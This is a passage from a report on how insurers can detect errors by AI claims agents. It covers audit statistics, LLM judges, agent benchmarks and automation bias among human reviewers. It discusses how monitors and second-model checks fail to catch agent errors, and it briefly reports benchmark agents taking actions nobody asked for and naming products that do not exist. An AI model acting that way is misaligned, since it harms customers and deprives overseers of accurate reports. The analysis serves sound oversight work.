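The last plan is far quicker and needs a quarter of the work, but it would miss a fault in any type of claim other than burst pipes, so only an insurer that already suspected a fault there would choose it. A reasonable compromise is to spread most of the audit across all claim types and check extra files wherever something has just changed, such as a prompt or a policy wording.

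Sorting by claim type may also miss a fault tied to one state's policy form, one phrase in customers' descriptions, or one data supplier. Staff can sort the same files in all these ways, but some small groups will then have high error rates by chance. Life insurers complained about a version of this problem in NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation Modernization* (2026), a collection of industry comments, noting that a 50 per cent exception rate based on two claims reflects a single transaction. A CUSUM works better than a percentage for small groups, because one error adds 1.386 to the total regardless of the group's size.

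### Looking every day

Many managers would skip the chart and run an ordinary significance test each morning on all the files audited so far. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed, and the manager raises an alarm when it falls below 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms holds for one test at a sample size fixed in advance. Every further look raises the chance of a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 100 such looks and found false positives in 37.6 per cent of them. With unlimited looks, a false alarm eventually becomes certain, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains.

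Anytime-valid tests keep the limit however often anyone looks. One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 1 per cent. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each wrong file multiplies it by 4, and each right file multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. If the error rate really is 1 per cent, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1

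The bet is fair, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever multiplies by 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the insurer raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the whole life of the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tried a test of this kind on 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. The test's false positive rate stayed below 5 per cent, while the conventional test's rose far above that level.

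The logarithm of the stake is the same running total as the CUSUM, except that it isn't reset to zero when it would fall below it. If the insurer starts the test on the day of the vendor's update, the stake reaches 20 in about a week. If the test started 60 days earlier, the stake will have shrunk to a tiny fraction of 1 during the good period, and recovering that loss takes about 38 more days. An insurer could restart the test at every known change to the model, prompt or data, but each restart adds a new 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A CUSUM is better for faults that arrive without notice, although it will occasionally raise a false alarm.

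Anytime-valid tests are also slower. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that such a test cannot be more powerful than the best test for a sample size fixed in advance, and that in practice it is less powerful. It also does not solve the problem of many charts. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes this point about physicists, who search for a signal in many places as well as over time. An insurer with 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk, could have up to a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring each stake to reach 400 instead of 20 brings the combined risk back to 5 per cent, but detection takes longer.

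### When the truth comes late, or never

All these methods depend on reviewers who decide files again within a day or so. An insurer that relies on customers to report mistakes will wait much longer to detect an error. Suppose the 60 wrong burst-pipe decisions a day are all denials, and 1 per cent of the affected customers complain, each 60 days after the denial. Complaints then start after 60 days and come in at 0.6 a day, so the tenth arrives around day 77, when the agent has made about 4,600 wrong decisions.

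The 1 per cent complaint rate is an assumption, but a higher rate would speed up detection less than one might expect. If 10 per cent complained, the tenth complaint would arrive around day 62, after about 3,700 wrong decisions. Most of the delay comes from the time each customer takes to complain. An insurer could shorten that time by telling customers plainly why it denied the claim and making it easy to object on the same day.

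Hospitals have a similar problem when they count deaths or failed implants within a fixed period, such as a year, because a yes-or-no chart cannot include a patient's result until the period ends. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) found that such a chart lagged about a year behind charts that count each failure as it happens and compare the total with the number expected so far. An insurer can likewise compare the appeals received to date with the usual number for denials of that age. It can then act before the appeal period closes, but it has no data until the first customers appeal.

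Some errors produce no complaints. A customer whom the agent overpays by $500 has little reason to report it, and the insurer may see only a gradual rise in claims costs. A customer who accepts an underpayment doesn't complain either. An audit sample catches both kinds of error because reviewers check the amount whether or not anyone has objected. To find callers whom the agent talked out of filing, reviewers also need recordings of calls that led to no claim.

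### Substitutes for the truth

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and proof of whether it was right, and puts it at months to years for insurance claims. During this period an insurer can watch for changes that often accompany errors.

The most common substitute is monitoring input drift, a change in the cases that reach the system, such as more claims from one region or more missing photographs. Solozobov tested a combination of indicators on about 590,000 card and online transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected every change that altered the inputs but missed every change that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. An input monitor would also miss the burst-pipe fault, because customers send in the same kinds of claims as before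 and only the agent's reading of them has changed.

A shift in the mix of outcomes is more useful here. Suppose the agent normally denies 20 of 100 burst-pipe claims a day, and 300 of 2,000 claims overall. If the extra errors are all denials, burst-pipe denials rise from 20 to 79, whereas chance would typically move them by about 4 either way. Anyone who checked that number would see the problem on the first day without reviewing any files.

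The change is much easier to miss in the company-wide figures, where total denials rise from 300 to 359. If claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 16, so the rise stands out. But with the same small correlation of 0.01 as before, perhaps because storms bring many similar claims at once, the standard deviation is about 73 and the rise is within normal daily variation.

Banks often summarise such shifts with the population stability index, which multiplies each category's change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old share, then adds the results. Solozobov notes that practitioners commonly treat 0.2 as a significant shift, with little theory behind it. The update gives an index of 1.6 for burst-pipe claims but about 0.006 for the whole company, so an insurer that monitored only the total would see nothing unusual.

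The mix of outcomes can also mislead. A hard freeze can change it even when every decision is right, and it may stay the same if an agent wrongly pays some claims and wrongly denies as many others. If a court rules that a certain kind of leak is covered and the agent keeps denying those claims, its denials become wrong although neither the inputs nor the outcomes have changed. Solozobov warns that estimates based on a model's confidence also tend to be too optimistic when the correct answers have changed.

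### Correcting an automated judge

A second language model can review all 2,000 decisions a day, which no team of people could do cheaply. But such a judge has biases, and these may be one-sided. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge shown mostly acceptable answers as examples then accepted too many answers, while one shown mostly unacceptable examples had no matching bias towards rejection. An insurer that gave its judge a representative set of past decisions, 99 per cent of them right, could unknowingly bias it towards accepting wrong ones.

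The insurer does not need an unbiased judge if it can measure the bias. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which combines a judge's verdicts on many cases with human verdicts on a few. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected error rate = judge's rate on all files − average of (judge − human) on the checked files

Each verdict counts as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Suppose that over 20 days the judge marks 2.5 per cent of 40,000 decisions as wrong. Reviewers check 400 random files and find 16 errors, while the judge marked only 8 of those files as wrong. The judge's rate is therefore too low by (16 − 8)/400, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 4.5 per cent. The reviewers' files alone would give 4 per cent. The corrected estimate is higher because the judge marked 2 per cent of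 the 400 files as wrong, compared with 2.5 per cent of all 40,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few errors.

The judge's value depends mainly on how often it disagrees with the reviewers. For a true error rate of 4 per cent, the paper's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.98 percentage points with 400 human-checked files and no judge. Adding a weak judge that flags 40 per cent of wrong decisions and 1 per cent of right ones reduces it only to 0.92. A strong judge that flags 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 0.2 per cent of right ones reduces it to 0.40, about as good as having people check 2,400 files. An insurer should therefore measure how often its judge disagrees with reviewers before cutting the human audit.

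The human sample also has to be large enough to contain errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items for its software, after earlier work found that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors. At a 4 per cent error rate, 15 files have a 54 per cent chance of containing no wrong decision, so they would often provide no information about what the judge misses. The human-checked files must also be drawn at random from the same period as the files the judge checks. A correction based on files from before the update would not show that the new model and the judge misread the same exclusion, which is a real possibility because different language models often choose the same wrong answer.

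*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with an anytime-valid alarm. In one test, a small language model answered questions, and the monitor received one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. From step 200 the model was given questions it could not answer, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came around step 530. Adding a judge moved it to about step 500, or about 450 with the strongest judge. In a separate test on images, a comparison method that used no human labels never raised an alarm.

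The gain is modest, and two features of the design make it less useful to an insurer. Zhang and colleagues by default allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25 per cent, much higher than the usual 5 per cent. Their alarm also responds to the average error rate since monitoring began, so errors that begin after a long good record would take longer to trigger it.

### What the regulators' tolerances would miss

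State examiners also use audit samples, but to check whether an insurer's error rate exceeds a benchmark. The NAIC handbook gives benchmarks of 7 per cent for claims and 10 per cent for other practices. Some states prohibit unfair conduct only when it is frequent enough to be a "general business practice", and in those states an error rate above the benchmark creates a presumption that the insurer has such a practice. The Washington Administrative Code, in *Procedures manuals*, adopts the handbook for all of that state's market conduct oversight.

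The benchmarks help determine when examiners look further, but staying below them does not make errors acceptable. NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014) states that the benchmarks create no "safe harbor", and under many state laws each violation counts separately.

Examiners start with a small sample. The handbook recommends 109 files for 10,000 or more claims. If three or fewer files contain errors, the examiners can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 7 per cent, and they normally stop. If four or five do, that doesn't prove a problem either, but the examiners draw a second, larger sample to estimate the actual rate.

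After the update, the insurer in the example has an overall error rate of about 4 per cent. Even if every wrong decision counts as a violation, about 36 per cent of first samples would contain three errors or fewer, and the examiners would stop there. The other 64 per cent would lead to a second sample, which would probably show a rate near 4 per cent, well below the benchmark. If the examiners drew their files from a full year in which the fault lasted 90 days, the average rate would be 1.7 per cent and about 88 per cent of first samples would pass.

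The agent could get all 100 burst-pipe claims wrong every day and still stay under the limit, because the insurer would make 119 wrong decisions out of 2,000, or just under 6 per cent. A benchmark for the whole claims department therefore can't protect customers who share an uncommon type of claim.

The handbook lets examiners sample a single group of claims. A sample of about 109 burst-pipe files from the 90 days would contain around 65 wrong decisions, which would make the error obvious. But the examiners would need a reason to choose burst pipes. The most likely reason is a cluster of complaints, which in this example would take more than two months to appear.

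## Experiments on how agents fail

The agent's error rate in the burst-pipe example was an assumption. Insurers don't publish these rates for their agents, so the closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers already know the right answer to every case. The tests in which agents use tools to act mostly involve shops, airlines and banks. In several of the insurance tests, a language model only reads a file and gives a verdict.

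### A customer with a hidden script

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, and several later tests build on it. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. In one script, a shopper who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief" wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent receives the company's written rules and tools for looking up orders, changing addresses and arranging returns. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the company's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

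The same kind of check would expose an insurance agent that tells a customer "your new car is covered" and never changes the policy. But an agent that breaks a rule by arranging a return without asking the customer to confirm can still pass, because it can reach the correct final state.

The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61 per cent of the 115 retail tasks and 35 per cent of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail conversations and attributed four to flaws in the tasks. In 55 per cent of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action. For example, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, and the agent exchanged one item straight away, which prevented the customer from exchanging a second. In the rest, the agent finished only part of the job, such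 as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them. An insurance AI agent with this weakness might update a family's home policy after a move but leave the car registered at the old address.

Yao and colleagues also removed the written rules. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61 to 57 per cent, which suggests that most of its successes came from common sense rather than the rules. On the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on cabin class and membership tier, its score fell from 33 to 11 per cent. Insurance exclusions are more like the airline's rules, since a sensible person often couldn't guess them. An insurer should therefore test its agent on cases where common sense gives the wrong answer, or the agent could pass while ignoring the written rules.

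### Succeeding on every try

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at the same task. If researchers run each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of eight, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so the task's pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21 per cent.

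GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of retail tasks when given one try, but less than 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all eight tries. With the same 61 per cent chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2 per cent of them. The real figure was much higher because the agent almost always succeeded at some tasks and often failed at others.

If an agent always fails at a task, it fails every customer who makes that request, but one trial before launch will reveal the problem, provided the insurer tests that task. A failure that occurs one time in five is easier to miss, because the agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single trial and a 33 per cent chance of passing five in a row. After launch, these failures may look like unrelated accidents even though they come from one weakness.

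### Scores in 2026

In June 2025 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, added a telecoms test. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the customer and the agent can use tools in this test, as when a technician talks someone through a repair. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, by 2026 leading models routinely completed more than 80 per cent of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks.

Errors in the test caused some of the early failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks. When they used only the other 26, accuracy rose for all the agents. An insurer's own test could contain similar errors, especially if it treats past claim decisions as the right answers.

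In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test around a fictional bank. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and some tools are mentioned only there, so an agent has to find them before it can use them. The average task needs about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5 per cent of the 97 tasks on one try. When the researchers gave the agents exactly the right documents, the best score was still only 40 per cent, so searching was not the main difficulty.

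A language model sorted the failures by cause, and Shi and colleagues describe four of the causes. The most common of these, inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions, accounted for about 23 per cent of failures. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed that the customer meant credit cards. Another 14.5 per cent came from products whose terms affect one another. About 5 per cent came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them. In about 4 per cent, agents believed what customers told them without checking. One customer, for example, said that the bank had approved all their disputes. A claimant who says "your colleague already approved the repair" could mislead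 an insurance agent in the same way.

Sierra also found that many models did what the task required and then took other actions nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card. If an insurance agent filed a claim the customer hadn't requested, it could raise the customer's next premium.

Scores on the bank test have since risen. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 scores 37.4 per cent on one try and 20.6 per cent when it must succeed on all four tries. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares many vendors' models, lists Qwen3.8 Max highest in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, at 51.3 per cent. The company dropped the test from its main index in September 2026, so the newest models may be missing from the list.

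Its replacement has 657 office workflows in finance, sales, support and other departments. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 per cent with scoring that gives partial credit for unfinished work but none if the agent breaks a rule. It completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 per cent of workflows. The lower figure better reflects what an insurance customer needs, because updating the billing system for a new car doesn't help the customer after a crash if the policy wasn't updated too.

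None of these scores predicts an insurer's error rate. The bank tasks concentrate on awkward combinations of rules, so agents would presumably do better on routine requests. But the simulated customers are easier to understand than real ones because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they lack real callers' colloquial language, bad grammar and varied expertise.

Phone calls are harder still. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents from three companies completed 31 to 51 per cent of tasks with clear audio, and 26 to 38 per cent with accents, background noise and interruptions. *τ-Voice* reports that a text model with reasoning completed 85 per cent of the same 278 tasks. Much of the gap between voice and text comes from the reasoning, since text models without it completed about 54 per cent. The most common obstacle was the identity check, which fails if the agent mishears one letter of a name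 or email address. These results date from March 2026, and newer voice models may do better. Even so, insurers that take claims by phone should not rely on tests that use typed messages.

### Tests on insurance work

The test closest to claims handling is *InsClaimBench* (2026), led from Fudan University in Shanghai. It contains 3,780 fictional motor, property and health claims based on real claim materials. Six language models judged whether each rule in a file was met, then answered three broader questions: whether the contract and claimant were eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covered it. Finally, the models decided whether to pay and how much. Four claims experts did the same work on about a tenth of the claim families.

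| | Six models | Claims experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pay or deny | 74–80% right | 97% right |
| Decision and amount | 48–73% right | 96% right (amount alone) |
| Event and cause of loss | 70–76% right | 98% right |
| Every rule in the file | At most 37% of files | 92% of files |

The best model was right on 95 per cent of individual rules, and the experts on 94 per cent. An average file has 23 rules, so a model with that accuracy still makes a mistake in most files. The experts' score of 92 per cent for whole files should be treated with some caution, because it is consistent with their score on individual rules only if they got most of the rules wrong in a few files.

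All six models did worst at judging the event and its cause, which was the one of the three broader questions that the experts answered best. This judgement includes deciding whether damage came from a burst pipe or a flood. The models also sometimes reached the right payment despite a wrong judgement. A reviewer who checked only the amount would pass those files, although the same mistake could produce a wrong payment on the next claim.

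To test this, the researchers changed selected facts in a file and left the rest alone. When the change should have reversed the answer to one of the three broader questions, models that had answered correctly for the original file answered incorrectly for the changed one in 29 to 40 per cent of cases. So an insurer that sees its agent handle ordinary burst-pipe claims correctly has learned little about how it will handle claims where the pipe had leaked for months.

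These models were not agents. They had a complete file in clean text and answered most of the questions in separate requests, so a wrong answer about the cause could not influence the coverage decision. About 90 per cent of the files were variants with altered facts, so close calls were probably more common than in an insurer's daily work. GPT-5.6 also generated the cases and took the test. These features could have raised or lowered the scores, but they are less likely to explain the gap between the models and the experts, because the experts worked on the same kind of file.

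Richardson and colleagues tested a multi-agent underwriting system, which decided 86.5 per cent of 635 fictional applications correctly. In 127 of them, a decisive fact was missing and no available source could supply it, so the right answer was to refer the application to a person. The system instead accepted or rejected 20 of these, compared with 55 for a single model. Of the 127 applications that contained one plainly stated breach of the rules, the system got 23 wrong, slightly more than the single model did.

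*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants to a simulated commercial underwriter, who revealed at most two facts at a time. The agent had to choose between similar tools and different versions of the same table. Professional underwriters helped design the rules and reviewed the 300 tasks for realism. The share of correct answers ranged from 30 to about 90 per cent. When the task was to recommend products, two small OpenAI models named products that were not in the company's guidelines 58 to 66 per cent of the time. An underwriter might notice an invented product, but a customer probably would not. The models date from 2025 and only advised an employee, so the test is weak evidence about agents that change policies themselves.

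More recent models do very well on some narrower tasks. For *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?*, the company Coverage Cat ran its own test, in which 12 models compared fictional offers and acted with the customer's permission. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, passed all 48 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 33 and Kimi K3 passed 25. A model with a perfect score could still make many errors, because by the rule of three, 48 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. At that rate, an insurer with 2,000 such transactions a day would have 120 failures a day.

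Other insurance tests resemble professional exams. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) tested 11 models on 14,430 questions, and *INSEva* (2025) found generally low scores on safety and compliance. *InsLogicBench*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, goes further by linking the facts of a claim to the policy clauses and the verdict. These tests can identify a model that doesn't understand insurance, but they can't show whether an agent would update the right policy.

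### The same case, a different answer

Rabanser and colleagues studied consistency directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the 26 sound airline tasks and 165 general tasks such as web research. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's consistency score is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in those that allowed it. Small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change an agent's answer.

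Complaints are harder to investigate when an agent can decide the same claim differently each time it runs. If an employee reruns a disputed claim and gets the right answer, the original decision may still have been the agent's mistake. The employee would need several reruns and the original log to tell whether the error was isolated or recurring.

The researchers also rephrased the requests and made some tool calls fail. Most models handled the failed calls well, but many were still sensitive to wording. An agent might handle "cancel my policy" correctly but mishandle "I don't want to renew". The affected customers would then have used similar wording rather than filed the same type of claim, so they could be missed by the audit plans in the previous section, which sort errors by claim type.

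Recent models were better at estimating their average success rate, but that isn't enough to decide which cases need a person. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence estimates its average perfectly, but its scores don't show which tenth of its answers are wrong. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones. An insurer that hands low-confidence calls to staff, as Liberate's threshold does, should test this ability on its own cases.

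Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over the 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks. The newest models broke rules less often on those tasks, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

### Mistakes that carry into later work

An agent's early mistake can also affect its later steps. Yao and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often on retail tasks that required more changes to the database. That alone doesn't prove that one mistake leads to another, because each change is another chance to go wrong. The conversations in the bank test give more direct evidence. Some agents settled early on one reading of a vague request and kept searching based on it instead of asking the customer what they meant.

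Stronger agents recovered better. According to Sierra, the weakest searched the documents once at the start and relied on what they found, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer said something new, such as that the problem was now a medical emergency. An insurer could test whether its agent does this by having a simulated caller report a burst pipe and mention ten minutes later that the wall had been damp since spring. If the answer on coverage doesn't change, the agent is probably still working from the first description.

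Mistakes can also pass from one agent to another, as Richardson and colleagues warn. They report scores for the whole team, which don't show how often one agent caught or repeated another's mistake. Insurers that split a claim between specialized agents, as Allianz does with its seven agents for spoiled food, have reason to measure this. For example, the weather agent might find a storm on the right day but in the wrong town. The payout agent could notice the mismatch, but checking the location is not its job. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this problem, so the insurer needs to plant errors in complete files and see whether any agent flags them.

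### Would a second model catch the error?

A second model is an independent check only if it makes mistakes on different cases from the first. The earlier studies of exam questions and forecasts found that models from different companies often share mistakes. The problem may be worse for claims, because a pay-or-deny decision has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

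Suppose each model is wrong on a share p of claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then:

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models each got 20 per cent of claims wrong, about the error rate of the best model in InsClaimBench, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of claims. The second model would catch 80 per cent of the first one's mistakes. If ρ, the correlation between their errors, were 0.40, the average that Begin and colleagues found between different small models in forecasting, both would be wrong on 10.4 per cent of claims and the second would catch only 48 per cent of the first one's mistakes. If ρ were 0.68, their figure for two copies of the same model, it would catch about 26 per cent. Forecasting errors are not claim errors, so the true values for an insurer could be quite different.

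Disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. If both have the same error rate, each will be right in half of their disagreements, however correlated their errors are. A person has to decide those cases, which at these error rates would be about 380 of 2,000 claims.

*InsClaimBench* gives some reason to expect models to make the same mistakes in insurance. All six models did worst on the cause of loss, and all six were less accurate on medical claims than on any other type. The figures do not show whether they failed on the same files, which an insurer would need to know. It could find out by running both models on a few hundred claims that experts have already decided and counting how many of the first model's errors the second repeats.

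Whether a second vendor's model would catch an error also depends on where the error comes from. In the burst-pipe example, one vendor's update caused the fault, so another vendor's model would probably have kept reading the exclusion correctly and disagreed with dozens of decisions on the first day. It would be much less useful if both models had made the same mistake from the start, or if a faulty weather feed had given both the same wrong date.

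## Experiments on human reviewers and automated monitors

Insurers rely on people to decide which model is right when two disagree about a claim, approve an agent's recommendations, take over difficult calls and respond to alerts. Researchers have measured how well people do this kind of work in online retail, courts, benefits offices and hospitals. None of these studies took place at an insurance company. The retail experiment and the tests of monitors involve AI agents, while most of the others involve AI tools that only give advice.

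### An AI agent in Alibaba's customer service

The closest field experiment ran in August 2024 on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 customer chats from 647 workers. Alibaba used employee numbers to assign 302 workers at random to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Both groups worked without the agent for the first two weeks of August, so the researchers could compare how each worker's results changed after the agent started on the 15th.

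The agent received only standardised problems, which made up 5.8 per cent of all chats and were mostly about payments and promotions. It worked out what the customer wanted, asked follow-up questions and applied Alibaba's written procedures. The supervising workers handled all other chats themselves, typically with about three open at once.

Two programs monitored the agent's chats. The sentiment monitor checked for wording that suggested frustration or doubts about the service. The intention monitor checked for a change in what the customer wanted, or a request outside the agent's permitted topics. When either detected a high risk, the system passed the chat to the supervising worker, who had to finish it. Workers could also watch the agent's chats and take one over without an alert. The agent finished only 35 per cent of its chats alone, or roughly 2 per cent of all the chats these workers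 received.

Across all standardised chats, the agent cut the average duration by about 15 per cent, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The study measured resolution by whether customers came back with the same problem within seven days. The main analysis found no clear change in this measure, although a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. Ratings for the chats that workers handled themselves rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats combined, service became about 3 per cent faster with no clear change in quality.

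The researchers compared the types of handover by matching 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone.

| Who finished the chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after an intention alert | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after a sentiment alert | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
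| Worker, without an alert | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues read changes in the logarithm of duration directly as percentages. The table converts them, so the 65 per cent reduction they report for chats without a handover becomes 48 per cent.)

Workers could therefore rescue a chat that the agent couldn't handle, but doing so took extra time. They did much worse once the customer was upset. Sentiment alerts usually came late in a chat, whereas workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier. After a sentiment alert, workers also sent fewer messages (8.9 on average, against about 10 after other handovers) and took the initiative less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats that seemed beyond repair. Pay may also have contributed, because workers earned a quality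 bonus on the chats they handled themselves, while Alibaba paid for the agent's chats by volume.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from late handovers. Sentiment alerts flagged chats that had already gone badly, while the matched chats were similar only at the start. Some customers in the flagged chats would have become angry with a human worker too. The lower ratings for late handovers are therefore weaker evidence than the overall results, which come from random assignment.

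Like Alibaba's agent, an insurer's agent for simple service requests would follow written procedures, talk directly to customers, and have supervisors who also do other work. But Taobao's customers usually find out within days whether a refund has arrived. An insurance customer who is told "your new car is covered" may give five stars and never call back, even if the agent didn't change the policy. Neither monitor would flag the conversation, because the customer is calm and the topic is permitted. The experiment included no check of whether the agent's answers were correct, so it provides little evidence about errors that go unnoticed. The agent also dates from 2024, and a newer one would probably need fewer handovers.

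### When reviewers accept a wrong suggestion

Many insurers have an employee approve the AI agent's recommendation rather than take over the conversation, as Allianz does for spoiled-food claims. This risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules without looking anything up. Most also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers scored 49 per cent on their own and 76 per cent with a chatbot that was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

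Wrong suggestions did serious damage. On the questions for which some caseworkers saw one, it lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points from a base of 38 per cent. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75 to 30 per cent, so many caseworkers accepted a wrong answer to a question they would probably have got right alone. (Only four questions were in the easy group, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

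The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and they reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions regardless of quality. If claims reviewers behave the same way, they will keep approving recommendations at the usual rate after a faulty model update. The caseworkers got no feedback during the test, though, and a reviewer who hears about successful appeals might become suspicious sooner.

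*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an even larger effect among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. Reviewers could come to trust an insurer's agent in the same way over months of good work before an update makes it worse.

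*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. The task resembles an insurance coverage check because the students had to find dates, amounts and addresses in a long file. In half the reviews, they used an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and showed the passage or table it relied on. With the assistant, their accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher and they took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

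Unaided review is not a reliable standard either. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case. The students had ten minutes and a checklist, so they may have had a better chance than staff would of catching the assistant's mistakes.

The setting closest to insurance claims is unemployment insurance in Colorado. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The state's adjudicators liked it, and its questions were better than those in old files. But in a randomised trial, adjudicators who used the tool worked no better or faster than those who didn't. An insurer that relied on staff opinions or a before-and-after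 comparison could easily have concluded that the tool worked. The tool may also have made adjudicators' work more alike. That is fairer to claimants when the suggestions are good, but if an insurer's tool never suggests asking how long a pipe had been leaking, more claims handlers may forget to ask.

### What reduces automation bias

The difference between the caseworkers and the law students suggests that people need the evidence in front of them. The caseworkers could check the chatbot only against their memory, while the students could compare each recommendation with the file. A fluent explanation is not a substitute for that evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A claims screen should therefore show the policy's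 exact wording and the customer's own description as well as the agent's account of them. Worledge and colleagues did not test their assistant without the quoted passages, so their experiment did not measure how much the passages themselves contributed.

Reviewers could also decide before they see the suggestion. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who had already read customers' product reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing an AI summary, whereas a summary that came first had more influence. However, people who decide first may ignore good advice. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), who gave their own answer first, were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Deciding first also removes most of the time savings, so an insurer would probably use it for audit samples and high-stakes denials rather than for every claim.

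The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. An insurer creates the same incentive if a reviewer can approve a denial with one click but has to write a justification to overturn it.

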